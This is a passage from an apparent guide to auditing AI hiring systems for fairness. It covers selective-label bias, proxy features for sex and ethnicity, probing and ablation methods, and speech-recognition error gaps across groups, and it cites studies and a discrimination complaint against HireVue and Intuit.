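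In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) assume that past decision-makers used only information that is also in the data. A model can then estimate each person's chances correctly, but error rates measured only on the people selected are misleading. If an employer hired only people with excellent CVs from one group, nearly all its successful hires from that group will score highly, but many able applicants from the group have weaker CVs and will fall below the cut-off.

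They tested this on New York police stops, using a model that predicts who is carrying a weapon. They adjusted the model so that, among people the police had stopped, it would wrongly target 11% of the innocent in every ethnic group. Across the city's population, they estimated that it would wrongly target 11% of innocent white people, 14 to 15% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people. Similarly, an employer that equalises error rates among its past hires could leave them unequal across all applicants. Which of the two results applies to an employer depends largely on whether its recruiters relied on useful information that was not recorded.

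### Learning from candidates a firm would have passed over

Li and colleagues studied a large American company that received 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés. The researchers trained two models on the earlier applicants who had reached an interview, to predict who would be hired, and then used each model to select interviewees from the later applicants.

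One model ranked people by their predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B is larger for applicants whose features are unusual in the training data. Interviewing these applicants risks spending time on weak candidates, but it provides outcomes that the records lack.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Hired after interview |
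|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. The impact ratio between them and all other applicants combined is about 0.69 for the recruiters and 0.29 for the ordinary model, with Black and Hispanic applicants selected at the lower rate in both cases. The ratio is about 0.47 for the exploring model, but there the other applicants were selected at the lower rate. Exploration found promising candidates whom the ordinary model ignored, but it did not produce equal selection rates.

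Both models used race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, which could itself be unlawful. Without these inputs, 14% of the people the exploring model chose to interview were Black or Hispanic, close to these groups' share of applicants. White people's share of interviewees fell to 23%, compared with about 30% of applicants.

Under bias reversal, if recruiters had held Black and Hispanic applicants to a higher bar using information missing from the data, a model trained only on interviewees should have favoured them. The ordinary model was trained this way, but it selected fewer of them than the recruiters did. One likely reason is that these applicants made up under 5% of hires, which was lower than their share of interviews. The records cannot show whether this lower share reflects their suitability or the judgement of the managers who made the hiring decisions.

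Li and colleagues could also test whether résumé screeners had useful information that wasn't recorded, because the company assigned applicants to them at random. A screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If screeners could spot talent that the data missed, the applicants passed by strict screeners should have been hired at a higher rate than those passed by lenient ones, but they weren't. This test pools all applicants, so an auditor who suspects that one group faces a higher bar should repeat it for each group separately, if the groups are large enough.

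The comparison used old records, so the models did not decide who was actually interviewed. They could update only on people they picked whom recruiters had also interviewed. If the exploring model picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from those five. In simulations where the researchers steadily raised the quality of Black applicants, the exploring model detected the change well before the ordinary one.

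Employers also explore a little by accident, because an inconsistent recruiter sometimes lets through a person who would normally be rejected, and that person's outcome enters the records. Cowgill, in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that machine learning offers the largest gains where human decisions are noisy in this way as well as biased.

### Checking the records

An auditor can start by comparing the people in the training data with current applicants, by group, job and year. Counts alone can miss differences within a group, for example if the women in the training data are mostly graduates and the women now applying are not. To find such differences, the auditor can train a separate classifier for each group to tell old records from new applications. If a classifier does no better than guessing, the two pools look alike on the recorded features for that group.

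A close match doesn't make the records fair. If Amazon's applicants in 2015 were as heavily male as those of the previous ten years, this check would have found nothing wrong. It also leaves out people who never saw the advertisement or decided not to apply.

The next step is to count what is missing for each group, one modality at a time, and then count the complete rows. These invented figures show why both counts matter:

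| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Readable CV | 980 | 970 |
| Biography | 900 | 880 |
| Photo | 800 | 640 |
| Usable recording | 850 | 680 |
| All four | 640 | 410 |
| All four, and a known outcome | 64 | 21 |

Group B makes up half the applicants but only a quarter of the rows that can train the full model. No single modality has a gap that large. The drop comes from discarding incomplete rows and then hiring fewer of the Group B applicants who remain. A vendor can avoid discarding rows by filling in missing values, but the table will not show whether those values are accurate or why a recording was unusable.

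Real outcome data can be very scarce. Of the nearly 49,000 early applicants in the study by Li and colleagues, 2,617 had interviews and only 296 had performance ratings. If those 296 had the same make-up as the company's hires, fewer than 15 were Black or Hispanic. Even with 15 people, a success rate of 50% would have a standard error of 13 percentage points.

To find out whether a group simply has too few rows, an auditor can plot a learning curve for it. This means training the model repeatedly on larger and larger random samples of the group's rows, keeping the other groups' rows fixed, and measuring the error each time on members of the group held back for testing. The curve often follows roughly this form:

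error(n) ≈ a + b · n^(−c)

Here n is the number of rows from the group, a is the level where the error settles, and b and c describe how quickly it gets there. If the curve is still falling at the largest sample, more rows should help. If it has flattened above the other groups' curves, more rows of the same kind won't close the gap, and the auditor should look at the features, the target or the loss.

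A high curve does not always mean a worse model. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that random errors in the recorded outcomes increase the amount of data a model needs and raise its measured error, even if its real accuracy is no lower. A low curve can also be misleading. In the example of groups A and B, ten times as many hires under the same rules would leave the predictions at 65% and 80%, and the curves would flatten without showing that both predictions are wrong.

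An auditor can reweight the hires to test whether the mismatch between hires and applicants affects the ranking. The auditor uses the recorded features to estimate each applicant's chance of being hired, then weights each hire by one divided by that chance. A hire with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times, to represent similar applicants who were rejected. If retraining with these weights changes the ranking substantially, the mix of people in the records was affecting it. This requires the recorded features of rejected applicants, which some employers delete.

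A few large weights can make the result unreliable. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a rough check for this. For example, ten people with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 20 provide about as much information as two equally weighted people. Kallus and Zhou capped their weights at 10, which makes estimates steadier but leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected.

Reweighting cannot correct for an unrecorded interview impression. In the example, everyone in group B has the same CV and so the same 30% chance of being hired. Each hire therefore gets the same weight, and the success rate stays at 80%. Selective labels may still be a problem even if reweighting leaves the ranking unchanged.

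Reweighting also fails for people who had no chance of being hired, because nobody like them has an outcome to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such gaps are common when experts make the decisions. They propose treating the experts' verdict as the true outcome wherever experts almost always agree. That may be reasonable for experienced doctors, but if recruiters reject a group out of shared prejudice, this method would add that prejudice to the training data.

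Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which evaluates a model without guessing missing outcomes. In hiring, an auditor would take the people accepted by the most lenient recruiter and remove those the model ranks lowest until the remaining share matches a stricter recruiter's acceptance rate. The auditor can then compare the outcomes of the people left with those of the people the stricter recruiter accepted. This works only if recruiters handle similar applicants, and it gives no information about people whom even the most lenient recruiter turned down.

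For applicants without recorded outcomes, the employer has to collect new ones, for instance by interviewing a random sample of applicants the model would reject. Interviews are much cheaper than hires, but they measure only how people perform in interviews. Small samples will also detect only large differences. With 50 people per group and pass rates near 50%, the estimated difference between two groups has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

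## Auditing features for group information they should not carry

Deleting the sex and ethnicity fields from an employer's records may not hide that information from the model. Software turns each application into features, some of which may be proxy features that reveal a person's group without naming it. A proxy feature that has no bearing on the job distorts the score.

Some proxies are relevant to the job. *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a warehouse job that involves heavy lifting. Strength is a proxy for sex, so a model that uses it will favour men, but American law allows this if the employer can show that strength is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An auditor who finds that a feature reveals sex therefore also has to find out whether the model uses that information and whether the job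 justifies it.

### How group membership survives deletion

Face-recognition networks learn to tell individuals apart without any labels for gender or ethnicity. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers could still identify gender from a widely used type of face embedding with 96.0% accuracy. They identified ethnicity with 90.0% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing among the four groups.

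Voice features include pitch, which is usually lower in men. CV fields can reveal a candidate's group through a school name, an employment gap or a mother tongue.

Group information in word choice is harder to spot. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, paired each of 30 real job profiles with 40 names and asked several language models to write a German CV for each pair. They then deleted the names and converted gendered job titles to a common form. A classifier trained on the remaining words could still tell the men's CVs from the women's, with an AUROC of 0.90 on CVs written by ChatGPT and 0.92 on those written by Gemini. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random man's CV and a random woman's CV in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5.

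The word that best predicted gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the language models used more often for women. They more often called men *Fachmann* or *Profi*. Every name came with the same profiles, so qualifications don't explain these differences. Whether a name was German or Turkish was much harder to predict from the text, with an AUROC of 0.50 for ChatGPT and 0.54 for Gemini.

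People leave such traces in their own writing too. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected the online biographies that FairCVdb later took its texts from. They trained models to predict each person's occupation from the biography, then retrained them after deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs".

To see how much information about gender was left, they trained separate classifiers on equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation could not help predict gender. A classifier using simple word counts identified gender with 65.5% accuracy, and a neural network with 68.2%. "Women", "husband" and "mother" were among the strongest predictors. Too many words correlate with gender for deleting them all to be feasible.

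The remaining clues affected the occupation models. Before the deletions, one model recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Across all 28 occupations, the gap between women's and men's recognition rates correlated at 0.82 to 0.86 with the share of women in the occupation. After the deletions, the gaps were smaller, but the correlation was still 0.71 to 0.74. A recruiter using such a model to search for surgeons would still tend to miss a larger share of the women than of the men.

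Each added modality can bring more clues to an applicant's group. Suppose each clue identifies an applicant's sex correctly 70% of the time and the clues' errors are independent. A majority vote of three clues is then right 78% of the time, and a vote of five is right 84%. Another modality can also restore information removed from the first. An employer that removes pronouns from a transcript but keeps the recording still has the applicant's voice, which can indicate sex.

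### Running a probe

To run a probe, an auditor needs each applicant's self-reported group and the features from two places in the model. Each modality's output just before fusion helps to locate the source of the group information. The features from a layer after fusion indicate how much of that information the ranking network keeps.

The auditor trains the probe on some applicants and tests it on others, keeping all of each person's material on the same side of the split. Otherwise the probe can match a person's second video to their first and repeat the label. Leininger and colleagues likewise kept CVs written from the same job profile on the same side of their split.

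An auditor should report a simple and a complex probe side by side, because either can mislead on its own. Öztürk and colleagues tested LEACE, a method that erases whatever a linear classifier could use to identify a group. A linear probe's accuracy on gender fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a neural network's stayed at 96%. However, the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that complex probes may infer information that the original model never uses.

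If 90% of applicants are men, a probe that always answers "man" is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each group, avoids this problem. Even then the result needs a baseline, which the auditor gets by shuffling the group labels among the applicants and repeating the whole procedure many times:

p = (1 + shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + all shuffles)

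A small *p* means that chance is unlikely to explain the result. With 50 shuffles it cannot fall below 1/51, or about 0.02.

In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) applied this to a model that screens TikTok videos. The groups were Vietnamese clips, English clips and clips with no detected language. On the text features, the probe's macro-F1, which averages performance over the groups, was 0.71, against 0.30 with shuffled labels. On the video features it was 0.34, against 0.33. The text features therefore carried information about language, while the probe detected none in the video features. Because the shuffled-label baseline can differ between modalities, an auditor should compare each score with its own baseline before comparing modalities.

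Shuffling cannot separate contamination from legitimate information that differs between groups. *TaCo* (2023) points out that occupation alone predicts gender with at least 62% accuracy in the full set of biographies. If a model needs to know the occupation, its features cannot be made less predictive of gender than that without reducing its accuracy at its task. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided the problem by balancing men and women within each occupation. An auditor can do something similar by training one probe on the job-related qualifications alone and another with the photo or voice features added, then comparing how accurately the two predict group membership.

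### Whether the model uses the information

The main objection to probes is that a model may ignore information that a probe can find, as FairCVtest's Neutral model illustrated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying neural networks, notes that a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) adds that a probe may succeed by detecting something correlated with the property it is meant to find. For example, a probe for ethnicity might be detecting the lighting in the photos.

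The objection is easiest to see in a model that computes its score as a weighted sum of features. Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues (2026), in *FairSSL*, write the gap between two groups' average scores as:

gap = w · (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here *w* is the list of weights, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the groups' average features. Suppose that men and women differ by 2 units in pitch, which has a weight of 0, and by 0.2 units in a measure of vocabulary, which has a weight of 0.5. A probe would predict gender far better from pitch, but the whole 0.1 gap in average scores comes from vocabulary. The last layer of a neural network often has this form, so an auditor can do the calculation there, but by that point the network has usually mixed the modalities.

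Ablation is a more direct test of whether the model uses group information. The auditor removes one modality without changing the model's weights and checks whether the gap between groups changes. When Subasi and Chudziak replaced the video frames with a blank one, the gap in the share of clips wrongly flagged fell from 8 percentage points to zero. But the model was now flagging every clip, which lowered its accuracy from 95% to 75%. Subasi and Chudziak concluded that the test showed only that the model could not work without video.

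A less disruptive version gives each applicant the photo features of another applicant, chosen at random. The model then receives realistic values that contain no information about the person it is scoring. If the impact ratio rises towards 1 over many swaps, the photos were contributing to the gap.

Swapping photos shows what the present model relies on. Retraining without them creates a new model, which may learn the same information from the voice, so the results show only how that replacement would behave.

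An auditor can also edit a single sign of group membership. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she" in the biographies. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predicted occupations changed, depending on the model, so those models were using the signs. A model that passed this test could still be using other signs that the swap leaves unchanged, such as "husband" or a women's college. As De-Arteaga and colleagues note, the test shows what the model would predict if the biography used the other gender's pronouns, rather than what it would predict if the person were of the other gender.

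### Words, voice and face in 733 mock interviews

Booth and colleagues tested the modalities separately and together in the study that introduced the warehouse example. That study had 733 participants, mostly undergraduates, and used much the same interviews and hireability ratings as their study of 511 students.

To make sure that any gap came from the features or the model, the researchers selected 262 men and 262 women with almost identical average ratings. Shortlisting the top tenth by those ratings gave an impact ratio of 1.0. They then trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on about 5,650 verbal features, 125 vocal ones and 250 visual ones. They repeated the training 100 times with different splits of the data. These are the average results:

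| Features | Rank correlation with ratings | AUROC for predicting gender | Correlation for women minus men | Impact ratio, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Vocal | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Visual | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Combined | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Adding voice and face to the words barely improved accuracy. The results also support the objection to probes. Vocal features predicted gender almost perfectly, yet the vocal model had the same impact ratio as the verbal one. Visual features predicted gender less well but produced a much worse ratio.

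Booth and colleagues conclude that combining modalities made the model less fair than using words alone, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The top tenth of 524 people is about 52 places, so the difference between ratios of 0.87 and 0.76 is roughly two places. Even if the scores were unrelated to gender, the ratio would average about 0.82 by chance on a shortlist of this length. The gap of 0.09 between the correlations for women and men is only a little more than one standard error. The 100 repetitions don't remove this uncertainty, because they all used the same people. Only the visual model's ratio of 0.52 is clearly lower than chance would explain.

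Other research is also inconclusive. Cheong and colleagues describe the findings on multimodal fairness as contradictory, since some studies report that adding modalities improves both accuracy and fairness.

Booth and colleagues then tried two remedies. In the first, they normalised each feature within each gender by subtracting that gender's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In the second, they trained a classifier to predict gender, deleted the ten features most useful for that prediction, and repeated the process until the classifier did no better than guessing.

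| Features | Remedy | Rank correlation with ratings | AUROC for predicting gender | Correlation for women minus men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | Normalised | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Verbal | Features removed | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Vocal | Normalised | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Vocal | Features removed | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Visual | Normalised | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
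| Visual | Features removed | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Combined | Normalised | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Combined | Features removed | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Normalising made the verbal features more revealing of gender, raising the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.99, probably because most people never use most words. Suppose 10% of women and 5% of men use a certain word. After women and men are normalised separately, a woman who doesn't use it gets a value of −0.33 and a man who doesn't gets −0.23, so a decision tree can tell them apart from that one number.

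Normalisation also raises a legal problem. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 barred American employers from adjusting employment test scores by group. Booth and colleagues adjusted the inputs rather than the final scores, but their method still treats identical recordings differently depending on the speaker's gender, and they advise against using it.

Removing features worked better, but it lowered the combined model's correlation with the ratings from 0.46 to 0.38. Men and women had nearly the same average rating, so knowing an applicant's gender would not have helped much on its own. Most of the drop probably came from losing other useful information in the deleted features.

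The reduced combined model was also hardly multimodal, since it kept about 3,760 verbal features, eight vocal ones and no visual ones. The paper still reports results for a reduced visual model, which are hard to interpret if that model had no features. An employer could get almost the same result from the reduced verbal model, which had a correlation of 0.36, without analysing faces or voices.

### Removing group information and what it costs

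Newer methods try to remove group information from an embedding while keeping the rest. Öztürk and colleagues compared their own method, TEMPER, with ten earlier ones on face embeddings. They measured usefulness as the share of same-person photo pairs the system recognised at an error rate of one wrong match per 1,000 pairs of strangers. Without any removal, the share was 97.6%. When gender could be predicted from the embeddings only slightly better than by guessing, the share was 82.4% with TEMPER and 76.7% with the best earlier method.

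Several older methods did much worse. No version of SensitiveNets, the method behind FairCVtest's cleaned faces, brought gender accuracy below 92% in this comparison. The researchers had to rebuild the method from its published description and used different embeddings, so their result doesn't overturn the original ones, but an auditor can't assume that the method works on a new system. Discarding part of each embedding, without using gender labels, beat four of the ten earlier methods over most of the range.

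Many removal methods, like SensitiveNets, train the features against a classifier that tries to identify the group. That classifier's failure is poor evidence that the group information is gone, because a new classifier may still find it. In one variant of TEMPER, the classifier used in training had fallen to 51.8% accuracy or less on gender, while a new one trained afterwards reached at least 62.2%. A vendor's claim to have removed gender therefore needs checking with newly trained classifiers.

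The information can also remain in another part of the model. *FairNVT* (2026) describes an image model that separates features related to the protected attribute from those needed for the task, and adds noise to the attribute features. The task features can still contain some information about the attribute, so the method also needs a fairness penalty during training.

Complete removal can create new errors when the groups differ in the target. Suppose the target marks 50% of men and 30% of women as suitable, and a model with no information about gender selects 40% of each. It must then be wrong about at least 10% of the men and 10% of the women. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, state the general rule:

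e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two groups' error rates, and π₁ and π₂ are the shares that the target marks as suitable.

Removal of group information was tested on five tabular datasets and two sets of chest X-rays, after half the positive cases from one group were deleted to create a large difference between groups. On a tabular dataset called Dutch, removal cut the gap in selection rates from 0.30 to 0.01, but the gap in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and the AUROC for the task fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The gap in error rates grew on four of the five tabular datasets. It shrank on the X-rays with almost no loss of accuracy, although probes could still partly identify the group.

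A milder approach removes group information only among people with the same target value. On the Dutch data, this kept the AUROC at 0.89 and reduced the gap in error rates to 0.03, but left a gap of 0.27 in selection rates. Parikh and colleagues prefer it to complete removal.

In hiring, preferring the milder approach makes sense only if the target is sound. If the gap between 50% and 30% comes from prejudiced ratings, the milder approach preserves it. Complete removal would then correct some of the scores it appears to get wrong, as Petkova's comparison with the unbiased scores suggests.

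Most of these methods need to know each applicant's group during training, but many employers have no record of ethnicity. *What's in a Name?* (2019) instead uses word embeddings of people's names, which reflect social associations with race and gender. Training discourages the model from making predictions that correlate with the name embedding. On the online biographies, this reduced both race and gender bias and barely lowered the share of people whose occupation the model recognised.

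An employer can also avoid much of the problem by choosing only features that have a plausible link to the skill being assessed. For *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*, Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020) collected interviews from 810 job seekers, mainly in the United States, Britain and India. Five experts decided which facial movements could plausibly indicate each of several social skills. They judged, for example, that a smile might indicate positive emotion but puckered lips would not. A model limited to those movements and a compressed set of voice features matched a deep-learning model on two of the three skills tested and was less accurate on the third. The researchers recommend the simpler model when the two perform about equally well.

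## Auditing features for context they leave out or measure badly

A feature can clearly relate to the job and still describe some applicants less accurately than others. Sometimes the features leave out a circumstance that matters, such as the reason for a career gap, or the measurement tool works less well for some people, as when transcription software gets more words wrong for a deaf speaker. Both are cases of deficiency, and the missing circumstances are close to what Xiao means by overlooked contextual signals.

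### Missing context

An employment gap can reveal an applicant's sex, but it is also hard to interpret without knowing its cause. Suppose an employer has these records of 400 past hires who had a year's gap on their CVs:

| Reason for the gap | Women | Men | Performed well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for a child | 250 | 50 | 60% |
| Dismissal for poor work | 50 | 50 | 30% |

Past hires without a gap also performed well 60% of the time. If the features record only that there was a gap, a model's best prediction for each of the 400 people with one is a 52.5% chance of performing well. An applicant who spent a year caring for a child then ranks below an otherwise identical applicant with no gap, although they are equally likely to do well. Most applicants who took a year off to care for a child are women.

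To fix this, the model needs the reason for the gap as an input. Adding sex instead would raise the prediction for women with a gap to 55%, which is still too low for the carers, and lower the prediction for men with a gap to 45%, which is worse for fathers who had looked after a child.

Grades have the same problem when the features leave out the circumstances in which a student earned them, such as working 25 hours a week. Fabris and colleagues note that recruiters favour graduates of prestigious institutions with particular extracurricular achievements, and that these achievements correlate with family background.

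Experience outside formal employment may not reach the model. If an application form has no field for unpaid work, someone who kept a charity's accounts for five years may appear in the data with zero years of bookkeeping. Xiao calls abilities that hiring systems overlook "invisible competencies" and suggests asking marginalised groups to help identify them, but does not measure how much they affect rankings. Software can also lose context that the applicant supplied, for example by cutting off long texts.

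### Why noise alone can exclude a group

In the career-gap example, the model underrates every carer. A group can also lose out when the errors are random and average zero.

Let *q* be an applicant's true quality, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of two equally large groups. The software measures it with a random error *e*, which gives a signal x = q + e. The signal's reliability, *r*, is the share of its variance that comes from *q*:

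r = 1 / (1 + variance of e)

The best estimate of *q* is then r · x. If half of the signal's variance is noise, for example, the estimate is half as far from the average as the signal is. The signal has a variance of 1/r, so the estimates have a variance of r² × 1/r = r and a standard deviation of √r.

If reliability is 0.8 in one group and 0.5 in the other, the scores' standard deviations are 0.89 and 0.71. Both groups average zero, but the less reliably measured group has fewer scores at either extreme.

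| Applicants selected overall | Selected from the group with reliability 0.8 | Selected from the group with reliability 0.5 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top hundredth | 1.65% | 0.35% | 0.21 |
| Top tenth | 12.6% | 7.4% | 0.59 |
| Top half | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Top nine-tenths | 87.4% | 92.6% | 0.94 |

A less reliable signal hurts the most able applicants most. Even when group means are equal (Cohen's *d* = 0), an applicant whose ability is two standard deviations above the mean has a 93% chance of making the top tenth with the more reliable signal and a 48% chance with the less reliable one.

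The economist Edmund Phelps described this mechanism in 1972 in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, an early paper on statistical discrimination. The employer in such a model need not be prejudiced. It makes the best use of its information, but has better information about one group.

The effect reverses when the employer selects more than half of the applicants, as in the table's last row, because people whose scores stay near the average are then unlikely to be rejected.

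It also reverses if the employer ranks people by the raw signals. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) analyses a selector who does not know that one group's estimates are noisier. In the example, the raw signals have a standard deviation of 1.41 in the noisier group and 1.12 in the other, so the noisier group has more extreme scores. The top tenth then contains 12.6% of the noisier group and 7.4% of the other. Many of those selected from the noisier group had lucky errors, so their average true quality is 1.16, compared with 1.69 for those selected from the other group, and they will seem to disappoint once hired.

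The result an employer gets depends on whether the model's inputs indicate that a measurement is noisy. Signs of group membership, poor sound quality or a confidence score from the transcription software might indicate this. Without such information, the model gives everyone's signal the same weight, and the noisier group's scores spread more widely.

In practice, measurement errors often affect some groups more than others. If transcription software loses 10% of one group's words and 30% of another's, the transcript of an answer with ten job-related terms will keep an average of nine for the first group and seven for the second. A model that rewards those terms will underrate the second group, even if the employer selects most applicants.

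### Error rates in speech recognition

The usual measure of transcription error is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words actually spoken

Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial speech recognition systems and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts that the gap remained when speakers in both groups used identical phrases, so it came from how the systems processed sound rather than from vocabulary.

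Recognisers have since become much more accurate. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate with every model. The table compares the 2020 average with two of these models, OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B:

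| System | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five commercial systems, 2020 | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.3% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

Qwen3-ASR is more accurate than Whisper for both groups, but the ratio between their error rates is much worse, so an employer who chose by ratio alone would pick Whisper. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as the relative gap. The comparison with 2020 is approximate because the recordings differ. Prompts read aloud are also probably easier to transcribe than improvised interview answers.

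In *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Roll and Graham tested ten speech recognition models on more than 300 varieties of English. They found that as models grew larger and more accurate for native speakers, the relative disadvantage of second-language speakers increased.

Some transcription errors are also harder to notice than others. Ginjala and colleagues measured an error rate of 19.0% for Whisper-large-v3 on recordings of people with Indian accents, compared with 17.6% for a much smaller version. About half of the larger model's errors were inserted words. It transcribed a sentence about growing sea monkeys as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", which a recruiter reading the transcript would have no reason to doubt.

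Recording conditions can widen the gaps between accents. When the researchers added silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the small Whisper model's error rate for African accents rose to 4.2 times its previous level, while the rate for Canadian accents barely changed. Interviewees who pause to think could trigger the same errors. Moderate background noise raised Qwen3-ASR's error rate from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but did not raise it for Canadian ones. An audit that uses only clean recordings would miss both effects.

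For people with speech disabilities, the error rate depends heavily on severity. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on speakers with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech. The leading services had error rates of about 1 to 2% for mild dysarthria, but every service exceeded 51% for severe dysarthria. With only eight speakers, the study is too small to give precise rates for disabled applicants in general, but it shows why an auditor should not combine them into a single average.

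In *EvolveCaptions* (2025), a small version of Whisper transcribed scripts read aloud by 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, with a median word error rate of 49.5%. Training the model on a few minutes of each person's own speech reduced errors for all 12, but the median was still 34.5%, or about one word in three.

### Faces, skin tone and disability

Older tests of face analysis also found large gaps. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru reported that commercial software for classifying gender from photos was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These results are weak evidence of how accurately current products measure a smile or a frown, which an interview model is more likely to use, so an auditor has to measure that error directly.

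Booth and colleagues read American law as barring face software used in hiring from taking skin colour into account to compensate for poorer performance on darker skin. The vendor would have to improve the software for everyone without using that information.

Faces can also affect how software transcribes speech. Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026), in *You Have a Face for Radio*, combined 150 audio recordings with 500 faces to make 75,000 lip-synced videos, then transcribed them with two models that use sound and image. Since every face appeared with the same recordings, any consistent difference in transcription between groups of faces had to come from the image.

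mWhisper-Flamingo, a specialist lip-reading model, showed the largest difference, 4.05 percentage points, between the faces of Indian men and those of Asian American men paired with Indian-accented speech. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed smaller differences, up to 2.73 points when the researchers added background chatter. Without that noise, both models were less accurate on average with video than with sound alone. An employer with clear recordings may therefore get better transcripts by leaving the video out.

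Some assessments test how well applicants read other people's faces. In October, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation's Emotify test. Applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions, and the ACLU argues that this task closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism. If so, a low score might reflect a disability that has no bearing on the job.

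### Whether transcription errors change the outcome

The ACLU makes the same kind of argument about deafness in its *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) against the software company Intuit and the interview vendor HireVue. The complaint concerns D.K., a Deaf and Indigenous woman who had worked for Intuit for several tax seasons and received a bonus each year. In 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit asked her to record a video interview on HireVue's platform.

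According to the complaint, D.K. asked for human captioning so she could follow the spoken questions. Intuit told her the platform had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions. After rejecting her, Intuit sent feedback advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

The complaint also alleges that HireVue's speech recognition was unlikely to transcribe her accurately and that its scoring software probably gave her a lower score as a result. It cites a study in which speech recognisers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. For Indigenous speakers, it cites research by Wassink and colleagues, which *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) summarises as finding more errors for speakers of Yakama English, a Native American variety, than for white or African American speakers from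 the same region.

Both companies told HR Dive that the complaint was entirely without merit. HireVue's chief executive said Intuit had not used a HireVue AI-based assessment, and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If HireVue is right, its AI cannot have lowered D.K.'s score, but the allegation about captions, which concerns whether she could understand the questions, would remain.

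There is also evidence that transcription errors do not always affect scores. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) trained separate scoring models on human transcripts and four kinds of automatic transcript from two sets of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 participants. The commercial services were less accurate for some groups in nearly all the comparisons by second-language status, race and gender, but this did not produce meaningful bias in the interview scores.

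One plausible reason is that scattered mistakes have little effect on a model that uses thousands of word features. The result may not hold for a deaf applicant whose transcript has half the words wrong, or for a model that searches the transcript for a few technical terms.

Errors in automatic subtitles can also affect human reviewers. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that these errors lowered viewers' ratings of both the speaker and the content. According to the paper, audiences may blame the speaker for the software's mistakes, which would further disadvantage people with non-standard accents. Employers that don't score candidates automatically should therefore still check the subtitles their recruiters read.

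### Measuring the error by group

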